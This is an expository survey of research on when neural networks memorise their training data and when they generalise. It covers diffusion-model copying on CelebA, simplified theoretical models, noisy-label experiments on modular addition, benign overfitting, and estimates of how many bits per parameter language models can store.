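Bonnaire and colleagues trained diffusion models on between 128 and 32,768 celebrity face photographs from the CelebA dataset, reduced to 32×32 greyscale pixels. They counted a generated image as a copy if its distance from the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance from the second nearest. With a network of 4 million parameters, image quality levelled off after about 100,000 steps, regardless of the number of training images, n. Copies began to appear at about 300n steps. With 1,024 training images, the model produced no copies after 190,000 steps, but after 1.62 million steps, 47.2% of its output consisted of copies.

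The two times coincide at about 330 images. Above that, the model generates good new images for a period that lengthens in proportion to n. With 32,768 images, copying should begin at about 9.8 million steps, long after quality stops improving.

Larger datasets delayed copying in proportion to their size n even when every image had been shown equally often after a given number of steps. Bonnaire and colleagues found this by training on 128 to 512 images with the full dataset at every step. They were testing whether copying begins after a fixed number of exposures to each image. That could have explained the delay with fixed batches of 512 images, where 300n steps show each image about 150,000 times for any n.

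Doubling the network's width roughly halved both the training time until it generated good images and the time until it copied training images, so the dataset size at which the two times coincide hardly changed. The experiments covered only three widths, with 1 to 16 million parameters.

A simplified model explains the two timescales. Its hidden layer has p fixed random units, and only the output layer learns. The loss is then quadratic, and training learns each of a set of independent directions at a speed proportional to its curvature. When p is much larger than n, and n much larger than the data dimension d, the directions fall into groups:

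- About d directions have curvatures of order p/d. They carry the denoiser for the true distribution, and the network learns them quickly.
- About n directions have curvatures of order p/n. They carry details of the particular training set, and the network learns them more slowly by a factor that grows as n/d.
- The remaining directions affect neither training nor test loss.

More data therefore slows memorisation without slowing the learning of the distribution. Bonnaire and colleagues suggest that the low-frequency bias of neural networks has the same effect in realistic models, because the memorising denoiser changes abruptly between training images.

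Above some dataset size, a network can no longer represent the memorising denoiser, so it never copies its training data, however long it trains. In the simplified model this happens when n exceeds p, though a little overfitting remains. The threshold for the CelebA networks is unknown. With 32,768 images, training and test loss were still close after 11 million steps, but copying was predicted to start only slightly before then.

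Marion and Wu found the same linear delay with 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. Larger networks memorised sooner but produced better images beforehand, which is hard to explain by capacity alone. Smaller batches improved the best images without delaying memorisation, once Marion and Wu allowed for the number of images processed. Larger steps improved the images and also delayed memorisation. They think the absence of copying in large models is largely explained, and that the open question is what a network learns before copying begins.

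A network may learn only part of the structure in its training data. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports experiments with diffusion models trained on data generated by a hierarchical grammar. With moderate amounts of data, the models learned only the lowest levels of the grammar before they began memorising. With more data, they learned the whole grammar first.

These results strongly support the order view, because the same network generalises or copies depending on when training stops. A fixed preference for small norm or large volume does not predict that the stopping time would matter.

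### How far the true denoiser falls short

*Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) calculates how much higher a network's training loss is when it learns the true distribution instead of memorising. The calculation uses the score, which is the direction in which noisy data become more probable fastest and is equivalent to the noise estimate. At each noise level, the difference in loss equals the average squared difference between the true score and the memorising score on noisy training examples. For data in well-separated clusters, the difference in loss at low noise is at least of order d/σ² unless the number of examples is exponential in d, so memorising still gives a lower loss at any realistic dataset size.

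The paper also constructs a ReLU network for each score. The memorising network's size grows roughly in proportion to n, while the other network's size depends on the required accuracy, not on n. Both results are upper bounds, so they do not prove that memorising needs the larger network. A separate, more direct result concerns the steepness of the scores. If the training images are far enough apart, the memorising score's steepness grows as 1/σ⁴ at low noise. The true score's steepness stays bounded for Gaussian data with some spread in every direction.

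A steep function generally needs large weights, so weight decay should discourage copying. In experiments on Gaussian clusters with 3,200 examples, moderate weight decay reduced copying and improved the learned distribution. With 10,000 examples, copying was rare anyway and strong weight decay did harm. Adding a penalty on weight norm can therefore reduce memorisation, but whatever implicit preference for small norm the CelebA networks had only delayed it.

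Shrinking a trained network reduces copying modestly. On 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, removing the 20% of attention heads that mattered least at low noise, then training further, cut the share of copies from 73.8% to 68.6%. Removing heads at random cut it to 66.9% but reduced image quality more.

### A ReLU network that never fits the noise

Diffusion models with enough capacity eventually memorise their training data. In *Simplicity bias and optimization threshold in two-layer ReLU networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2024) proved that a network can instead never reach zero training loss. They studied two-layer ReLU networks trained on n examples whose labels are a linear function of d inputs plus noise. If n is at least of order d³ log d and the starting weights are small, gradient flow ends close to the ordinary least-squares fit, however wide the network is.

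1. While the weights are tiny, each hidden unit changes direction much faster than it changes size.
2. Each unit turns towards an average of the training inputs on which it is active, weighted by their answers. With few examples, this can leave units pointing in many directions. With many, the noise averages out and only two directions remain, along the true function's slope and opposite to it.
3. Every unit therefore joins one of two groups, and each group acts as a single unit.
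4. The groups grow until each gives the least-squares fit to its half of the data. The remaining errors are mostly noise, which two effective units cannot fit, and the gradient is zero.

The network has reached a local minimum. Other weights would fit every noisy label, but training can't reach them because no units point in the necessary directions. The network's error beyond the unavoidable noise shrinks in proportion to d/n, where d is the input dimension and n is the number of training examples.

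The theorem relies on restrictive assumptions about the inputs and starting weights, so Boursier and Flammarion also ran experiments without them. They trained a network with five inputs and 10,000 hidden units until it converged. With fewer than about 3,000 examples, it fitted all the noise and did much worse on new inputs than least squares. With more, it no longer fitted the noise, and its test loss came close to the noise level. The share of units pointing nearly along or opposite to the least-squares slope rose from 31% at 500 examples to 91% at 5,000.

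The stability limit on large steps can also keep a network from fitting noise, but it doesn't explain the effect here, which persisted with arbitrarily small steps. Norm theorems for exact fits don't apply because training never finds one, and the volume of zero-loss solutions doesn't matter if training cannot reach them. This is a pure case of the order view, because the network learns the simple function and never begins the later, memorising stage. It is unclear whether the same mechanism works in large networks, where the threshold may depend differently on dimension.

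### The rule and its exceptions in one network

A network that fits wrong labels can still learn the rule behind the correct ones. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks on half the table for addition modulo 113, after replacing up to 80% of the training answers with random wrong ones. To reach the lowest loss, a network must memorise the wrong answers, but it can either memorise the correct ones or compute them.

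At 80% noise, learning the rule alone hardly lowers the loss. A network that has learned the rule and the noise rate, but not which answers are wrong, has a cross-entropy loss of about 4.28, compared with 4.73 for guessing. But the correct answer to each sum is still 28 times as likely to appear as any particular wrong one, so the rule is still detectable in the data.

Liu and Lu separated the rule from the exceptions using the cosines of the circle algorithm. For each hidden unit, they found the strongest frequency in its weights to the candidate answers, then removed every other frequency from all of the unit's weights. The filtered network was almost perfectly accurate on unseen pairs, even when 80% of the training answers had been wrong. A network built from the removed frequencies still reproduced many of the memorised wrong answers but was poor at addition.

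The filter's design relies on knowing that the solution is periodic, but periodicity is only part of the rule. The circle algorithm also requires the phases of the two input cosines to add up to the phase of the answer cosine. The trained units approximately satisfied this condition, and the filter leaves phases unchanged, so training must have aligned them.

The same filtering was less effective in a transformer. Keeping only 20 frequencies in its output layer lowered accuracy on the memorised wrong answers from 100% to 36.8% and raised accuracy on unseen pairs from 76.8% to 87.8%. Selecting whole units, without altering their weights, improved the two-layer networks much less than filtering did, so the rule and the exceptions evidently share units.

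In this case training reached the optimum, so the volume and norm views do apply. Description length shows why a solution that combines the rule with memorised exceptions could be preferred. Listing all 6,384 or so training answers takes about 43,500 bits. Listing only the wrong ones and their positions takes about 39,400, so including the rule saves bits if it takes fewer than about 4,100 to describe. A similar argument applies to weight norm, because a network that computes the correct answers has to store only the exceptions. With strong enough weight decay, or too few units, the networks left wrong answers unlearned and often gave the correct answer instead.

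The order of learning is less clear. Liu and Lu report that the networks fitted wrong labels slightly before correct ones in the first few passes through the data, contrary to the usual finding that networks learn patterns first. They attribute this to full-batch training, which can push harder to fit each example in a small group of wrong labels. Their evidence for the same effect on MNIST is weak. With 5% wrong labels, accuracy after one pass was 10.87% on the wrong labels and 2.86% on the correct ones. If the wrong labels were spread evenly over the other nine digits, a network that had memorised nothing and identified the correct digit 2.86% of the time would match about 10.8% of the wrong labels by chance. After the second pass, accuracy on the correct labels was already 46.29%.

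### When fitting noise does little harm

In benign overfitting, a model fits noisy answers exactly and still predicts almost as well as possible. The linear model of Nakkiran and colleagues did this by storing wrong labels on markers that new examples don't have. A variant of this model replaces the markers with D random inputs of typical size v, which every example has, and keeps one input of size 1 that carries the rule.

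For least squares started from zero on n examples, the damage stays small under two conditions. First, D must be much larger than n, so that the random inputs of a new example barely resemble those of any training example. The stored corrections then mostly cancel, adding a squared error of about n/D times the noise variance. Second, n must be much larger than Dv², for the same reason that strong markers favoured memorising over the rule. With n = 1,000, D = 100,000 and v = 0.01, the extra error is about 1% of the noise variance and the informative input keeps about 99% of its proper weight.

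Boursier and Flammarion point out that benign overfitting needs the dimension to grow along with the data. In a fixed dimension, a network that fits all the noise either keeps some error however much data it gets (tempered overfitting) or has an error that grows without limit (catastrophic overfitting). Their network with five inputs did well when trained on many examples because it did not fit the noise.

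Benign overfitting supports the norm view, but a small norm keeps predictions accurate on new inputs only when the data have enough directions in which the model can store noise without much affecting them. This does not protect a diffusion model, because each step of generation moves the sample closer to the training images the model has stored, whereas new inputs to a classifier rarely fall close to a stored exception.

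### Cases that occur only once

Memorising can be necessary for the best accuracy. The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman argued in 2020 that natural data contain many rare kinds of example, such as an unusual breed of dog or a bird photographed from behind. If a kind appears only once in the training set, the other examples say little about its label. The learner also can't tell whether the example is a mistake or the first sample of a kind that will appear again. Feldman counts an example as memorised if the model gets its label right when the example is in the training set but probably would not otherwise.

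How much accuracy a learner loses by not memorising such examples depends on how often their kinds recur. The Good-Turing estimate of the share of new inputs whose kind appeared exactly once in training is 2N₂/n, where N₂ is the number of kinds that appeared exactly twice and n is the number of training examples. With 10,000 training photographs and 1,000 kinds that appeared twice, that share is 20%, so a learner that ignored every one-off example would have to guess on a fifth of new inputs. Memorising all the one-off examples is better if most of their labels are correct and examples of the same kind resemble each other, even though the learner also memorises the wrong labels.

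A stored answer can therefore help with new inputs, and the best network may combine rules with many memorised examples. In that case, stopping training early would reduce accuracy, even though it protects diffusion models from memorising, because rare cases have few training examples and the network tends to learn them late. A strong penalty on the weights similarly reduces accuracy.

However, generative models can memorise typical examples before rare ones. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026), diffusion models trained on artificial data with no repeated examples reproduced typical examples earlier than unusual ones. They also memorised common fragments before whole examples. Shared structure evidently speeds up memorising as well as learning the rule.

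### How much language models store

A language model's correct answer may come from memory or from a general ability. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by measuring compression. A model that assigns probability P to a text can encode it in about log₂(1/P) bits. If a reference model of the general language needs 100 bits for a sentence and the trained model needs 70, the trained model has memorised 30 bits about that sentence. An arithmetic answer that the reference model can work out adds little to the number of memorised bits.

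Researchers measured how much transformers can memorise by training them on random strings, which have no rule to learn. The total number of memorised bits rose with the amount of data and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with twice as many digits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra digits held no additional training data.

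On ordinary text, models memorised individual passages until the data exceeded their capacity. With more data, they memorised less about each passage and relied more on reusable patterns. Test loss peaked around the point where capacity ran out, then fell again. Morris and colleagues compare this change to grokking, although it comes from adding data rather than training longer.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store about 29 billion bits. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size trained on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.002 bits per token. Such a model is not overparameterised for its training text and cannot come close to being a lookup table for it, regardless of the optimiser's bias. It can still store selected passages, because the bits need not be spread evenly across the text. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports that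 memorisation is strongest in answers to factual questions, where it increases with model size, and weaker in translation and reasoning.

Other measurements give different capacities:

| Measured on | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|
| Random strings, GPT-style transformers | about 3.6 |
| Invented biographies, each fact seen 1,000 times | about 2 |
| Invented biographies, each fact seen 100 times | about 1 |
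| Random strings, small adapter added to a pretrained model | at least 2.0 |
| Random answers, small transformers for modular arithmetic | about 0.8 |

The biography figures come from work by Allen-Zhu and Li that Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) review in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* The adapter figure comes from *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026), which trained a small set of extra weights while the original model stayed fixed. The last figure is the capacity estimate that Song and Ye used in their grokking experiments. Training time explains part of the spread, so 3.6 is an estimate for particular models and data, not a constant for all transformers.

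Basareh and colleagues question whether capacity grows in proportion to size. They trained one-layer transformers on up to 49,920 random facts, with up to 40,000 exposures to each fact and a separate search for good training settings. The number of facts a model could store perfectly grew exponentially with its width. But this result leaves out the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for every entity and relation and grew with the number of facts. The number of facts stored therefore did not grow exponentially with the total number of parameters.

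Adding regularities to the facts, such as relations that hold in both directions, reduced the width the transformers needed to fit the same number of facts. The networks reached perfect training accuracy and used the regularities to store less, as the description-length version of the volume view would predict. Ordinary language models cannot be tested in the same way, because they have too little capacity to memorise all their training text.
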